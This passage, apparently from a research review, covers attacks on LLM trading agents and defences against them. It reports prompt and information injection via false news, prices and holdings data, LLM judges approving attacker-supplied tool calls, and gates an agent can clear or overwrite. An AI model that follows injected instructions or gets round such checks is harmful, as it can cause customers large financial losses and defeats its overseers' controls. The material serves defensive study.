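A trading agent could combine the two timings by judging orders before sending them and judging quotes, articles and account balances after fetching them. The fetched content is then available to inspect, and fetching it does nothing that would need to be reversed. The experiment changed the timing for all tools together, so it doesn't show how well this combination would work.

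### The larger attack set and direct injection

Jia and colleagues also ran FinHarness on FinVault's full set of 856 attacks. It let through 20.1%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-4o at every step and 24.1% for GPT-4o mini. The differences are smaller than in the main test, and this set has no legitimate tasks, so it can't measure how the extra protection affects them.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of attack. Forged documents succeeded in 4 of 56 cases against FinHarness and 18 of 56 against GPT-4o mini alone. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 3 of 16 cases against FinHarness and 10 of 16 against GPT-4o mini alone. Direct injection, where the user supplies the action for the agent to take, succeeded more often against FinHarness, in 6 of 24 cases instead of 2. The 24 cases came from only three templates, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable, but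 the records show how FinHarness failed.

In one attack, the user asked the agent to change an audit finding to 500,000 yuan and supplied a ready-made tool call that gave "Data entry error correction" as the reason. GPT-4o mini approved the first change. The total then crossed 1.0 and GPT-4o judged the next three steps, but it approved them too because they appeared to match the user's request. The context FinHarness supplied included the attacker's explanation. GPT-4o mini alone did better, partly because its agent often got stuck in repeated lookups, which is not a desirable form of protection.

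In another attack, someone posing as a colleague asked for executives' pay data during an audit that covered only a branch's transactions. GPT-4o mini approved the first attempt, which scored 0.22. The agent took several steps to fill in missing parameters and then got the data. The window's total score never exceeded 1.0, so GPT-4o never reviewed the case.

Jia and colleagues suggest rejecting ready-made tool calls in user messages and checking requests for sensitive data against the declared scope of the audit. Both are fixed rules that could run before either judge. In trading, the scope check would compare an order with the customer's list of permitted symbols, which the policy gate should do anyway.

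In a small test on the financial part of Agent-SafetyBench, with the same settings, FinHarness reduced successful attacks from 11 of 27 to 6, but it also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 10 of 26 to 5. After Jia and colleagues excluded the 16 legitimate tasks that contained injected instructions, the agent completed 5 of the remaining 10 with FinHarness and 6 without it.

The fixed rules contributed little to this result. FinHarness didn't recognise the new tools and gave them a default score of 0.04, and no step in the 16 tasks with injected instructions scored above that. The language-model judge had to detect, for example, that a question about a GitHub user was unrelated to a search for bank payees. A developer who moved FinHarness to a brokerage account would first have to assign scores to the account's order tools.

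### Which layers do the work

Jia and colleagues didn't remove FinHarness's monitors one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributes. In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system for general agents. The system cleans incoming text, checks proposed tool calls, restricts access to risky tools, and saves the agent's state so it can be restored after an attack. The layers also affect each other. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, a language model has to judge every later call. After detecting an attack, the system withdraws the most dangerous tools first and can eventually leave the agent with read-only access.

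Taking the order tool away from an agent that has read a suspicious article could be useful in trading, but restoring a saved state would not reverse a filled order. SafeHarness also gives back one level of access after five safe actions, so an attacker might only have to wait for the agent to make a few harmless lookups.

Lin and colleagues tested 200 tasks under five kinds of attack, using two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and three agent designs. With the simplest design and the non-reasoning mode, attacks succeeded 49.2% of the time without protection and 26.4% with SafeHarness. The rate was 38.7% with a safety prompt alone, 44.8% with a reimplementation of LlamaFirewall, and 45.0% with an input and output filter. The filter and the LlamaFirewall reimplementation both did worse than the prompt in all six combinations of mode and design.

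Lin and colleagues argue that all four layers are necessary because each protects a different stage of the agent's work, but they didn't test this by removing one. Their task completion rate counts any meaningful response, so it doesn't measure how often harmless requests are approved. GPT-4o mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the grader of the results, so it may have missed the same attacks in both roles.

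*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) provides the clearest financial example of what one layer adds. It tests checks for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets, using 140 harmful scenarios and 120 legitimate ones. The system simulates a transaction and checks its effects against a policy. It then attaches conditions, such as the minimum amount the wallet must receive, which work like a limit price for the entire wallet. If any condition fails, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

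Simulation and policy checks alone prevented 81 of the 140 harmful scenarios. Adding the conditions raised this to 131. In all 50 additional scenarios, the attacker changed prices or contracts after the check but before the transaction went through. The nine remaining failures were slow drains, each made up of 20 to 30 trades that individually stayed within the rules. A session budget of $5,000 limited the largest of these losses to $4,760. The full system allowed 117 of the 120 legitimate transactions.

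A simple list of permitted contracts and recipients prevented 100 harmful scenarios. All 40 of its failures were attacks that changed something after the check, so it must have stopped the nine slow drains that the full system missed. Used together, the list and the full system would have prevented every harmful scenario in the set. The list would presumably also have refused the ten legitimate trades that used an honest exchange outside it. Ghosh wrote both the scenarios and the defence, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

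Ghosh also found that showing a language-model reviewer a clean simulation made it more likely to approve an attack that took effect later. FinHarness failed on direct injection in a similar way, because its judge received context that made the attack look reasonable. Passing information between checks can therefore make them fail together.

*TradeGauntlet* shows which rules in a gate block the most orders. The gate rejected 89 orders across Claude Sonnet 5.5's market-making sessions. Of these, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels the agent could use, 16 would have traded against Sonnet's own orders, and 9 exceeded a cap on the total quantity waiting to trade. In sessions without the gate, the only alerts came from Sonnet trading against its own orders. The price-level limit therefore caused most of the rejections but prevented no violation that appeared in these tests. It might still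 be useful against an agent that tried to manipulate the market.

The gate reduced alerts to zero, but this was guaranteed because it rejects exactly the orders that would have caused them. On a separate buying task, neither Sonnet nor Haiku caused any alerts even without a gate, but the cap on total quantity still reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by five percentage points (interval 0.5 to 10).

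Order limits can greatly reduce losses while most attacks still succeed. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, tested limits on position size, borrowing and order frequency using three months of cryptocurrency prices. Attack success fell only from 100% to 72.8%, but the account's largest drop from a previous peak shrank from 46.4% to 3.2%. The system can shrink an excessive order instead of blocking it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Smaller positions also reduce losses from ordinary bad trades, so the smaller drop doesn't measure protection from attackers. Three of the five authors work for a trading company, True Trading.

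Returns are also a poor way to judge a layer. In a simulated market, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found higher average returns with the risk gate off, but an average of 62.3 rejected orders, compared with 22.0 with it on. The gate had been reducing position sizes before the agent sent its orders. *LiveOption* (2026) replayed options trades with a check for duplicate closing orders, which can turn a closed position into a new one in the opposite direction. In trades around company earnings, the check acted in only 6 of 283 episodes across three models and barely changed average returns. Such a check could still be worthwhile, because it takes few resources to run and the error it prevents could occasionally be expensive.

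The benefit of a stack also depends on the model it is used with. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a layered defence on two small open models, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded against either. The larger model completed 100% of legitimate tasks with the defence and 99% without it. The smaller one completed 44% with it and 50% without it, but this difference is uncertain enough that the defence may have reduced completion substantially or not at all. One of the simpler defences raised the smaller model's completion rate by 21 percentage points, because it blocked unauthorised calls that the model made even when it was not under attack.

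*NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents in simulated control rooms and found that a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by about 10 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails recognise structured requests, while Haiku wrote more of its harmful responses as ordinary prose. That could explain why the guardrails didn't help Haiku, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them. A trading agent can only place an order through a structured tool call, so a check on that call shouldn't have this gap.

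Most of the improvement in a layered system may come from one part of it. In tests on groups of general-purpose agents, *MAS-Guard* (2026) found that protecting each agent separately left an attack success rate of 7.8%, and adding checks on the meaning of messages between agents reduced it to 5.1%. *ChannelGuard* (2026) recommends recording which layer stopped each attack, because in its tests the protection sometimes came from the model provider's own filter or from the agent model. A developer who credited that protection to their own checks could lose it by switching models.

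## Simulated-market tests of manipulated news and account data

A back-test can measure how an attack changes the value of an account. It replays past prices and lets the agent trade against them, so a researcher can run the agent once with the original information and once with altered information, then compare the two balances. FinVault and similar benchmarks count harmful actions but don't measure this effect.

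*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of manipulated news and account data on two kinds of agent in a simulated market. An adaptive agent decides which tools to call and when. A procedural agent always analyses the market, then decides what to trade, then places the orders. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index over one October. The back-test left out fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price the order gets).

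Yan and colleagues divide a trading agent into four components, which gather information, form a strategy, track the account and execute trades. Their experiments alter the first three, one at a time. The table shows the return for the month with unaltered and altered data.

| Altered part | Adaptive agent, honest / altered | Procedural agent, honest / altered |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | 11.59% / 5.26% | no matching run / 5.83% |
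| The agent's instructions | 7.81% / 0.89% | 0.91% / 0.57% |
| Stored record of past trades | 7.81% / 1.88% | 0.99% / −0.17% |
| Current holdings, as reported to the agent | 7.81% / 9.83% | 0.91% / −61.02% |

### False news and false prices

In the news test, Yan and colleagues replaced the stories about selected stocks with fabricated ones and left the prices unchanged. The adaptive agent's return fell from 11.59% to 5.26%, a difference of about $317 on $5,000. It had earned 7.81% without the extra news feed, so using the feed with false stories was worse than not having it.

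Genuine news also made the agent take more risk. Its largest holding averaged 26% of the portfolio without the news feed and 43% with it, and peaked at 80%. A cap on how much the agent could put into one stock would have limited this risk with or without an attack. The cap would not have identified the false stories, and an input screen or an intent check would probably have missed them too.

Yan and colleagues say that the procedural agent stayed close to its honest result when it read false news. Their figures don't support this, because they include no procedural run with genuine news. The agent earned 5.83% with false news, far above the 0.91% and 0.99% it earned with honest data in the other tests, which suggests that the setup was different.

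In another test, a compromised tool server sent the adaptive agent false prices as well as false news. Microsoft and Apple appeared to lose about 60% of their value in a day and recover the next. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the apparent bargains, sold everything after the apparent recovery, and then wrongly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings. A second price source would have immediately shown that a fall of that size was false. A limit order at the false price would also have gone unfilled, because the shares actually cost about two and a half times as much.

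### False account data

The largest loss came from a false report of the agent's own holdings. Yan and colleagues altered the function the procedural agent used to read its positions, so that it always reported some shares of a certain stock. Each time the agent rebalanced, it sold the shares it appeared to hold. The back-test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so the agent's short position kept growing while the market rose.

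A 0.91% gain became a 61.02% loss. Average position use, the value of the agent's positions as a share of its capital, rose from 20.78% to 646.86%. At its worst, the account was down 92% from its peak. (The paper also gives a final balance of $1,928.82, which would be a loss of 61.4%.)

The same kind of attack raised the adaptive agent's return. The false report it received showed no holdings of a stock it had already bought, so it kept buying, and the stock went up. A developer who looked only at returns would have counted this as an improvement.

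An LLM judge would probably have approved each of the procedural agent's sales, because selling part of a holding is a normal step in rebalancing and the judge would have received the same false holdings data. A common rule against spending more than the available cash would also have missed them, because a short sale brings cash in. A daily cap on order value would only have slowed the damage. At $2,000 a day, the agent could still have built a $40,000 short position in 20 trading days.

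A ban on short selling would have worked, because the gate would have rejected any sale of shares the account didn't own. A worst-case-loss check would also have rejected the first short sale, because a share price can rise without limit, which makes the possible loss unlimited. A cap on total exposure that counted short positions would have allowed some short selling but stopped the agent from adding to the position once it reached the cap.

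All of these rules must use the account's true positions. If the gate had read them through the altered function, every short sale would have looked like the sale of shares the account owned. A gate that is more lenient with orders that reduce exposure would have been even easier to fool. The back-test kept the true positions in a separate record that the attack never touched, so a gate with its own connection to that record would have stopped the short sales. Comparing the two records before each order would also have revealed the attack. Yan and colleagues didn't test any defences, but these rules depend on simple arithmetic, so they would almost certainly have prevented most of the loss.

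Order limits would have done less against the false trading history, which Yan and colleagues created by adding fictitious trades to the files where the agents stored their positions. The agents made worse decisions for a month without borrowing heavily or taking extreme positions, and the adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%. The remedy is again to check the agent's records against the broker's.

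### Attacks on instructions and attacks on information

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compare prompt injection, which attacks the agent's instructions, with information injection, which attacks the evidence it trades on. If the agent's policy is to sell on bad news, it will sell on false bad news without breaking any of its rules.

The main agent was a short program that called GPT-4o mini once per decision. It followed price trends and received market data, technical indicators and news for 15 US stocks. The attacker could only post text in public. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did with honest data.

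Attacks on information succeeded in 61.7% of 3,750 runs, compared with 13.8% of 3,000 runs for attacks on instructions. Wang and Saxena repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack and saw no changes, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. Among the information attacks, fabricated facts succeeded most often (79.1%) and vague claims about sentiment least often (50.7%). Two fabricated reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time.

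The size of the gap probably depends on the agent. One of the four groups of instruction attacks tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Excluding that group raises the success rate of instruction attacks to 16.2%. In Chen and colleagues' simulated brokerage, where agents had order tools, injected instructions succeeded up to 60% of the time.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap. The researchers tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over the first quarter of 2026. When they altered a tenth of the source material, fabricated news pushed the team to the attacker's chosen decision in about 20% of the cases where it would have decided otherwise, and instructions hidden in social media posts did so in about 27%. Their success criterion was stricter because it required the decision to match the attacker's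 target. The two attacks also reached different agents in the team, but the results still suggest that developers need to defend against both.

### What the false news did to the accounts

Wang and Saxena ran a trading agent through two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 in cash and $10,000 of margin. Repeated false good news led it to put about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power, into the stock the attacker chose. Repeated false bad news led it to sell the stock or not buy it.

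The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they made money depended on how the market moved. Accounts fed false good news ended up $1,309 richer on average than with honest news. Most of that gain came from one stock, the chipmaker Micron, and the average for the other five was $590. Their falls along the way were also larger, by an average of 7.9 percentage points. False bad news cost accounts an average of $309. A single false item had little effect in either direction.

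Na and colleagues also found that changing agents' decisions often caused little financial loss. Their most successful attack altered the input to the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision, and changed 97.2% of the decisions it could have changed. Each attempt cost a $100,000 account $43 on average, and the typical successful attack cost nothing, often because the new decision didn't change the account's position. Sustained attacks did more harm. Without an attack, a team that decided by majority vote beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points, but continually planting news removed almost all of that advantage.

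### Larger models, teams of agents and cautious settings

Wang and Saxena tested several changes a developer might make in the hope of protecting the agent. The table gives attack success for each. The tests used different attacks and stocks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 45.0% |
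| Conservative trading mode instead of medium | 55% | 28% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then the trader | 75% | 28% |
| Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, then the trader | 75% | 9% |
| Three analysts debating, then the trader | 75% | 74% |

Fabricated indicators and fabricated agreement between sources did not change GPT-4o's decisions, probably because they contradicted the market data it was given. But false facts changed 93% of its decisions, since nothing in that data could disprove them. False facts changed fewer of GPT-5's decisions (43%), but fabricated indicators changed 60%. The GPT-5 test covered only five attacks on five stocks.

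Models from other companies did no better overall. In a separate test that presented the fake item as an ordinary headline among the other news, the attacks changed 46% to 72% of decisions by four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate. When the same content appeared in a separate block marked as adversarial, Sonnet ignored it every time. So some models can use a warning about a source, but false stories in a real feed come without one.

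Conservative mode prevented every attack on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have left alone, but it didn't help with the two the agent had planned to buy, where attacks still changed 70% of decisions. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't help. Those headlines were about the economy in general, so the test doesn't show what would happen if other outlets contradicted the false story.

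The aggregator gave the best result. The false story reached at least one agent in every run, but with the aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary and usually didn't act on the story. In the debate, the analysts persuaded each other to agree, and the trader acted on their consensus. The three analysts shared one news feed, so neither the debate nor the aggregator had independent evidence.

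Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate of about zero for the aggregator, but the test gave it hardly any legitimate trading to block, because the agent traded only one of the eight stocks when the news was honest. The test also included no genuine breaking news of the kind the attacks imitated, so an aggregator that hedges every dramatic report would get the same score, even though it would miss real events.

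Other tests found that agent teams gave varying levels of protection. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), hostile social media posts badly damaged a single agent's risk-adjusted returns but did much less harm to a team whose analysts reported through two coordinators. Na and colleagues found that the protection depended on the direction of the attack. With GPT-4.1 and a majority vote among three analysts, planted news produced a sale 0.7% of the time but a purchase 44.2% of the time. The other analysts already leaned towards buying, so one misled analyst was often enough to complete a majority.

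The successful attack on the risk manager also shows why the placement of a check matters. The risk manager was supposed to enforce safety limits, but it was a language model with the final say, so misleading it bypassed everything the other agents had done. A fixed order limit placed after the risk manager would still have applied. The attacker needed access to the risk manager's input, which someone who can only publish news doesn't have.

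### True statements that mislead

Information attacks are hard to filter because a false report can look exactly like a true one. Wang and Saxena tested a false report that changed every decision. When they removed its signs of credibility, such as the attribution to a source, but kept the claim the same, it changed none. Real news contains the same signs, so a filter that reads only the text can't block more of the convincing fakes without also blocking more of the genuine reports that resemble them.

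The second problem remains even if the filter knows which reports are true. In their study of options agents, Wang and Saxena argue that when an attacker says nothing false, "the text gives a filter nothing to catch". A content filter looks for injected instructions, invented figures or forged sources, and a selection of accurate statements contains none of them. The harm comes from how the agent acts on those statements, for example by dropping the protective half of a put spread.

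A filter that fact-checks items one at a time cannot detect selective reporting. Suppose there are ten accurate reports about X, six unfavourable and four favourable, and somebody circulates only the favourable ones. All four pass, because the problem is that the other six are missing. A check that searched for missing reports could notice the imbalance, but it would have to decide which missing facts matter, which is the same judgement the agent was supposed to make. Honest analysts also leave things out, so a selective account is not by itself a sign of an attack.

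There is less evidence about how well such attacks work. The options study bases its argument on how options pay off and didn't test it on a running agent. The closest attack in *Fake News, Real Crashes* uses a few selected indicators and succeeded 52.5% of the time, but it also tells the agent to decide on those indicators alone, so it is partly an attack on instructions. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) includes a method that makes financial text sound more dramatic without changing any facts. Wang and Saxena cite a success rate of 26.67% for that system's misinformation on Bitcoin data, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of tone alone. The options study also cites work on price-setting agents, whose decisions shifted when the commentary or the order of competitors changed but the data stayed the same. It therefore seems likely that accurate but slanted text can influence a trading agent,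 but nobody has shown how often it leads to a dangerous order.

### Checking where information comes from

Source authentication would stop an anonymous post from passing as a company announcement. For example, an agent could ignore a claimed resignation unless it matched a filing in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database of company documents. None of the 26 systems in the options study authenticates its text sources.

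A signature can prove who sent a message but not whether the message is true. In 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's real Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Authentication also doesn't prevent selective reporting by a genuine source, and a strict authentication rule would exclude true reports that appear before any official filing.

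Signing works better for account data because the broker is the single authority. If the agent and the gate accept positions only in messages signed by the broker, a compromised tool server can't add fake shares. The attack that caused the 61% loss in *TradeTrap* would then fail, as long as nothing could alter the positions after the agent's software verified them.

Comparing several feeds can catch false news and false prices, but only if the feeds are independent. Ten websites that copy one report provide no more evidence than the original. Attackers can also post the same claim from several accounts, and in the main experiment this kind of false agreement changed 61.6% of decisions. Waiting for a second source takes time, which matters to an agent that tries to trade before others have read the news. If an attacker uses only true statements, other sources will confirm them, so the agent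 may trust the slanted story more.

Some claims don't need a second source because code can recompute them. If an article lists an option's implied volatility as 30%, the agent's software can calculate the figure from the current bid and ask prices and discard the article's number if the result is 80%. Code can also recompute technical indicators, which are calculated from past prices. GPT-5's 60% failure rate on fabricated indicators is a good reason to check them in code rather than rely on the model to notice. However, calculations on market data can't establish whether an executive has resigned, and an accurate figure passes the check even if the writer chose it to mislead.

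Limits on orders don't depend on detecting bad information, so they work equally well whether the news is false, selective or mistaken. Suppose false news persuades the agent to buy a stock that then falls 30%. The account loses $4,800 if it holds $16,000 of the stock, but only $600 if each holding is limited to $2,000. However, the limit also shrinks good trades, and it can't prevent a bad sale. In the back-test, false bad news cost between $670 and $799 on three of the six stocks because the agent didn't hold them while their prices rose, and a cap on purchases would not have helped.

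Wang and Saxena suggest a limit so that no single unverified item can change the portfolio by more than a set fraction. The agent could then place a small order on early news and buy more once the news is confirmed. But it is hard to know which item caused a trade. If the gate relies on the agent's explanation, an agent that has read a false story and a genuine filing might cite only the filing. A simpler rule would apply the limit whenever the agent had recently read unverified news about the stock.

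### The cost of removing news

*TradeTrap* gives a rough idea of what a very strict filter would cost. The adaptive agent earned 11.59% with the extra news and 7.81% without it. A filter that removed all of this news would have cost 3.78 percentage points in a month without false news and gained 2.55 points in a month with it. Removing the news would therefore raise average returns only if more than about 60% of months contained false news. One month of results can't support a precise threshold, and the agent took more risk when it had news, so its higher return overstates the benefit. But attacks would still have to be very common to justify removing all news.

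A more selective filter would remove less useful information, but it is hard to choose what to filter out. False reports about regulators and company insiders changed the agent's decisions most often, at 67% and 64% respectively, but genuine reports on these subjects are the ones an agent most needs to read. Wang and Saxena recommend measuring how many attacks succeed at a fixed rate of false alarms on genuine news, so that developers can see how much useful information each defence removes.

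### Replayed prices and untested combinations

In a back-test, prices follow their historical path whatever the agent reads or does, so a false story that a company is in trouble doesn't move its price. In a live market, other traders might believe the story and sell. The price would then fall, which would seem to confirm the story, and an agent that checked the price before acting would be more likely to sell near the bottom. Real losses from false news could therefore be larger than simulated ones, and checking news against market prices could work less well than it does in a back-test.

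If many agents reacted to the same story in the same way, their own orders would also affect the price, which is the risk that Mao and colleagues raised. If 1,000 agents each placed an order for $16,000, they would trade $16 million of the stock at about the same time. How far that would move the price depends on the stock and on who would take the other side of the trades. Wang and Saxena's back-test didn't model this effect, so they predicted the crashes in their paper's title but didn't observe them.

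The tests also covered only one or two months of mostly rising markets, so they can't show how an agent that has borrowed money behaves in a long market decline. *TradeTrap* gives one result for each condition, with no range, so some of its smaller differences may be due to chance. Na and colleagues' test used daily closing prices with no trading costs, which favours agents that trade often. *TradeTrap*'s back-test also left out trading costs, which matters because altered instructions raised the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391 in the month.

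None of these experiments tested false news on an agent protected by an input screen, an intent check and a policy gate. Wang and Saxena plausibly argue that filters designed to find injected instructions would miss their attacks, but they didn't test one. Their example defence combines a text filter, a trust score based on market data and agreement between sources, and a cap that tightens as trust falls. It is the closest these papers come to a layered guardrail against planted news, but Wang and Saxena report no results for it.

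## Surveys of the safeguards in trading agents on offer

Most trading agents that people can use today have only a few of the checks described so far, and they lack the ones most likely to catch planted news. Wang and Saxena found this for agents that trade options, in the same survey as the example of the missing $95 put. They checked the code and documentation of 26 systems for 18 safeguards. They didn't run any of the agents, so their results don't show whether the safeguards work.

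### How the survey chose and scored 26 systems

Six searches of the code-hosting site GitHub returned 765 projects, which a keyword filter reduced to 468. Wang and Saxena read those and kept 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or vetoes options trades, or can be set up to do so. The most common reasons for excluding a project were that it wasn't a trading system (114 projects), that no language model took part in the decision (52), or that it copied another project (46).

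Developers created 198 of the 215 projects in 2026, including 129 in the two weeks around a programming contest that required every entry to trade options. 136 of the projects mention Alpaca, the contest's lead partner. On GitHub, where users can star projects they like, 161 had no stars. Wang and Saxena expect developers to abandon many of the projects.

Scoring all 215 would have taken too long, so Wang and Saxena scored four smaller groups. Three of the groups contain every system of their kind that they found: broker interfaces, academic systems, and open-source projects with at least 20 stars. They may have missed some, because 12 of the 26 systems came from outside the GitHub screen, including openalgo, the project with the most stars in the sample.

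The nine systems in the fourth group were chosen to cover designs missing from the other three groups, such as an agent whose model can only reject trades that ordinary code has proposed. This group can't show how common a safeguard is, because systems with unusual designs probably have unusual safeguards too.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Limit on orders outside the model |
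|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, hand-picked | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

The hand-picked group makes the overall results look better than they should. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten (45%) have a limit outside the model, but six of those ten are hand-picked. In the other groups, only 4 of 15 (27%) have one. Of those 15, 13 can trade without any required human step and 11 can incur unlimited losses.

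A safeguard got full marks if code, settings or the broker's rules enforced it outside the model. It got partial marks if it was optional, if the agent could satisfy it alone, or if it depended on the model following an instruction. It got no marks if the public documents didn't mention it. Lumibot, a popular trading framework, got partial marks on 17 of the 18 safeguards and full marks on none. Almost all its protections are instructions to the model or settings that the operator can turn on.

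Wang and Saxena scored the most permissive configuration that each system's code or documentation allows. For example, schwab-mcp, an unofficial link to Charles Schwab accounts, asks a person to approve each order through the chat service Discord. But a documented option called "jesus-take-the-wheel" removes the approval, so schwab-mcp counts among the 17 systems that can trade with no mandatory human step. The survey therefore doesn't show how most people use these systems.

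The scores probably contain some errors. One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the 13 that Wang and Saxena added later. A second pass, also with a language model's help, rechecked the most important scores for the added systems, but no second person scored them independently. The results also describe a single date, and brokers change their documentation monthly.

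### Few checks on inputs, some limits on orders

None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of the text it reads or checks market data against an independent feed. Of the 22 that can place orders, 20 enforce no input checks outside the model. The false headlines and prices from the simulated-market tests would probably reach the model in nearly all of these systems. No system has a documented full test against attackers, and only four have a documented partial one.

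The choice of systems matters less for this result, because the figure is zero in every group. The result is a little unfair to brokers, because their MCP servers only supply quotes and accept orders. The customer's agent usually finds its news elsewhere, so the broker cannot authenticate it. The same is true of unofficial servers such as schwab-mcp. But the sample also includes complete agents that gather their own news, and none of their developers had built a check outside the model to authenticate it either.

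Not all ten systems with a limit outside the model have a numerical one. Wang and Saxena also give full marks if a person must approve every order, and three of the ten appear to qualify that way: Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Vida, an open-source agent for the Deribit cryptocurrency exchange. Vida's software waits up to 30 seconds for a person to respond before proceeding. Under the survey's description, it could then send the order without an answer, which would make the approval fail-open.

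Four systems enforce a limit on the worst-case loss, including the Alpaca and Robinhood interfaces. The survey's evidence for these two is mainly that the brokers don't allow uncovered options. That is weaker protection than a loss limit set by the customer, because a permitted position can still lose more than the customer wants to risk.

Five systems can expose an account to unlimited loss and enforce neither a limit on orders nor a check on text sources or market data. Three of them are broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull. OKX's tool sends option orders straight to OKX's exchange. Public's server checks only that the order is well formed. Webull advertises limits on order size and value, and its code contains them, but neither of the two routines that check option orders uses them.

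Judging by stars, the systems with the most safeguards had almost no users. Two projects, alpaca-options-agent and Agentic-Trader, enforced eight safeguards each. The first had no stars and traded only with simulated money, and the second had three stars. No broker interface enforced more than three safeguards. Of the two open-source projects with the most stars, openalgo (2,722) enforced two safeguards and lumibot (2,086) enforced none.

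However, the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety. Alpaca's interface gets full marks on only one safeguard, but the broker bans uncovered options, which rules out unlimited loss. Stars are also a poor measure of use, since they don't count a broker's customers. A better reason to worry about the popular projects is that other developers build on them. openalgo has 1,275 forks (modifiable copies), so a missing check there could spread to many agents.

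### Gates that an agent can clear

Of the 17 systems that can trade with no mandatory human step, seven have a gate, but the agent can clear it, it is off by default, or a setting removes it. In trading_skills, a set of tools for options traders, the model turns a dry run into a live order by changing one true-or-false parameter. In trade-it-mcp, the agent drafts an order and then decides for itself when to execute it. An attacker who controls the agent could get past either gate.

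The survey puts schwab-mcp in the same category, but its gate is stronger. Approval can only be removed by a person who starts the server with that option, so an attacker who can only plant text for the agent to read can't remove it. The survey counts OpenProphet, an agent that trades on its own, as having no gate. OpenProphet has some limits, but the agent can overwrite the part of the program that contains them with a single call.

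Among the checks that an agent can clear by itself, tastytrade's dry-run token is the best documented. According to tastytrade's current developer page, *MCP Server*, each token works once and only for the exact order that the agent tested. An agent therefore can't test an order for 40 shares and then send one for 400, but it can still test and send an order for 400. Changes to existing orders also require a token, so an agent can't place a small order and then enlarge it without testing the change. Cancellations don't require one, so a single call could cancel an order meant to limit a loss.

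The server also rejects any order that would use more than $50,000 of buying power, a limit that the customer can change. The survey therefore gives tastytrade full marks for an order limit, even though the agent can clear the token step. However, the default is far too high to stop the mistaken order for 400 shares, which costs $19,600 when the customer wanted to spend $2,000. The limit applies to each order separately. For uncovered options, it caps the buying power that the broker sets aside, but the position can lose more than that.

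In its announcement, tastytrade told customers that placing or changing an order requires "a separate confirmation before it is sent". The developer page describes this confirmation as a token that the agent obtains, although a customer could reasonably expect to confirm the order personally. The customer's AI application may also ask for permission the first time it uses each tool, but if the customer chooses to allow the tool from then on, nobody has to review later orders.

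Some of the server's other design choices are more cautious. A read-only setting blocks every tool that could change the account. If the customer misspells the test environment's name when selecting it, the server uses it anyway. But if the customer doesn't select an environment, the server connects to the real account. tastytrade explains that the test environment can't supply all the market data, so making it the default would teach people to override the setting without thinking.

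### How brokers' designs differ

An industry test in September 2026 found that 7 of 14 brokers offered their own MCP server for agents. The table compares the eight interfaces in Wang and Saxena's survey. The entry for Robinhood's approval step comes from the company's product page for agents, *Put institutional power to work*.

| Interface | Step before an order goes out | Uncovered options |
|---|---|---|
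| Interactive Brokers | Customer reviews and submits every order | Yes, if the account has approval |
| TradeStation | Customer approves every order | Yes, if the account has approval |
| Robinhood | Customer approval, on by default | No |
| tastytrade | Dry-run token that the agent gets itself | Yes, if the account has approval |
| Alpaca | None | No |
| OKX | None | Yes |
| Public | None | Yes |
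| Webull | None | Yes |

Interactive Brokers has the clearest separation between the agent and the order. At the time of the survey, its AI tool could only draft instructions, which the customer then reviewed and submitted on a separate screen. TradeStation also required explicit approval for every trade. These steps prevent unattended trading, but they don't limit the possible loss. Either agent can propose any order the account is permitted to place, including an uncovered put that the customer might approve as routine.

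Alpaca's server sends option orders without a confirmation, preview or dry run. But the brokerage rejects uncovered option orders from every customer, whatever the agent has read or decided.

Some of the danger in the put-spread example remains. Alpaca lets a customer sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. An agent with $10,000 of spare cash could leave out the $95 put, sell only the $100 put for $1 per share, and lose up to $9,900. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that a manipulated put can leave the account holding a falling stock instead of cash. But they class the attack that removes the protective put as out of reach at Alpaca, which seems right only for accounts without enough cash. Robinhood also allows puts backed by cash, so the same objection applies there.

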